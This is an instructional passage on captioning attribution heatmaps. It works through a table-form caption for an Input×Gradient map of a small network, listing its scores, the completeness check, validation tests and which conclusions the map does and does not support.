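Sarpong and Commey argue that no attribution method is free of assumptions, so a heatmap should come with the assumptions behind it. For a photograph, the caption should state whether the map explains one class score or the difference between two, the limits of the colour scale, and how the software combined the three colour channels.

The caption below is for a signed Input×Gradient map of the small network at (2, 0.9). The map has only two cells, but the caption's headings would also suit a larger map.

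| Part of the caption | Entry |
|---|---|
| Scores shown | 6 for x1 and 0.9 for x2 |
| Output explained | The network's single output, 4.9 |
| Baseline | None chosen, though any feature with the value 0 automatically scores 0 |
| Post-processing | None; the map keeps signs and sizes |
| Completeness error | 0 with the bias total of −2, which the map doesn't show; 2 without it |
| Removal test | Passed for the ranking: setting x1 to 0 lowers the output by 2.2, and setting x2 to 0 lowers it by 0.9 |
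| Weight test | Passed: replacing the output weights (1, 3, 2) with (−2, 1, 0.5) changes the scores to (−3, 0.45) |
| Direct queries | Passed: raising or lowering either feature by 0.05 changes the output as the gradient (3, 1) predicts |
| Range | The linear formula holds for every input within 0.07 of (2, 0.9) |
| Conclusion supported | Within that range, a change in x1 has three times the effect of an equal change in x2 (each score divided by its input value) |
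| First conclusion not supported | "Without x1, the output would be 6 lower." Setting x1 to 0 lowers it by only 2.2 |
| Second conclusion not supported | "The network is more sensitive to x1 than to x2 on similar inputs." At (1.8, 0.9) the gradient is (1, 3) |
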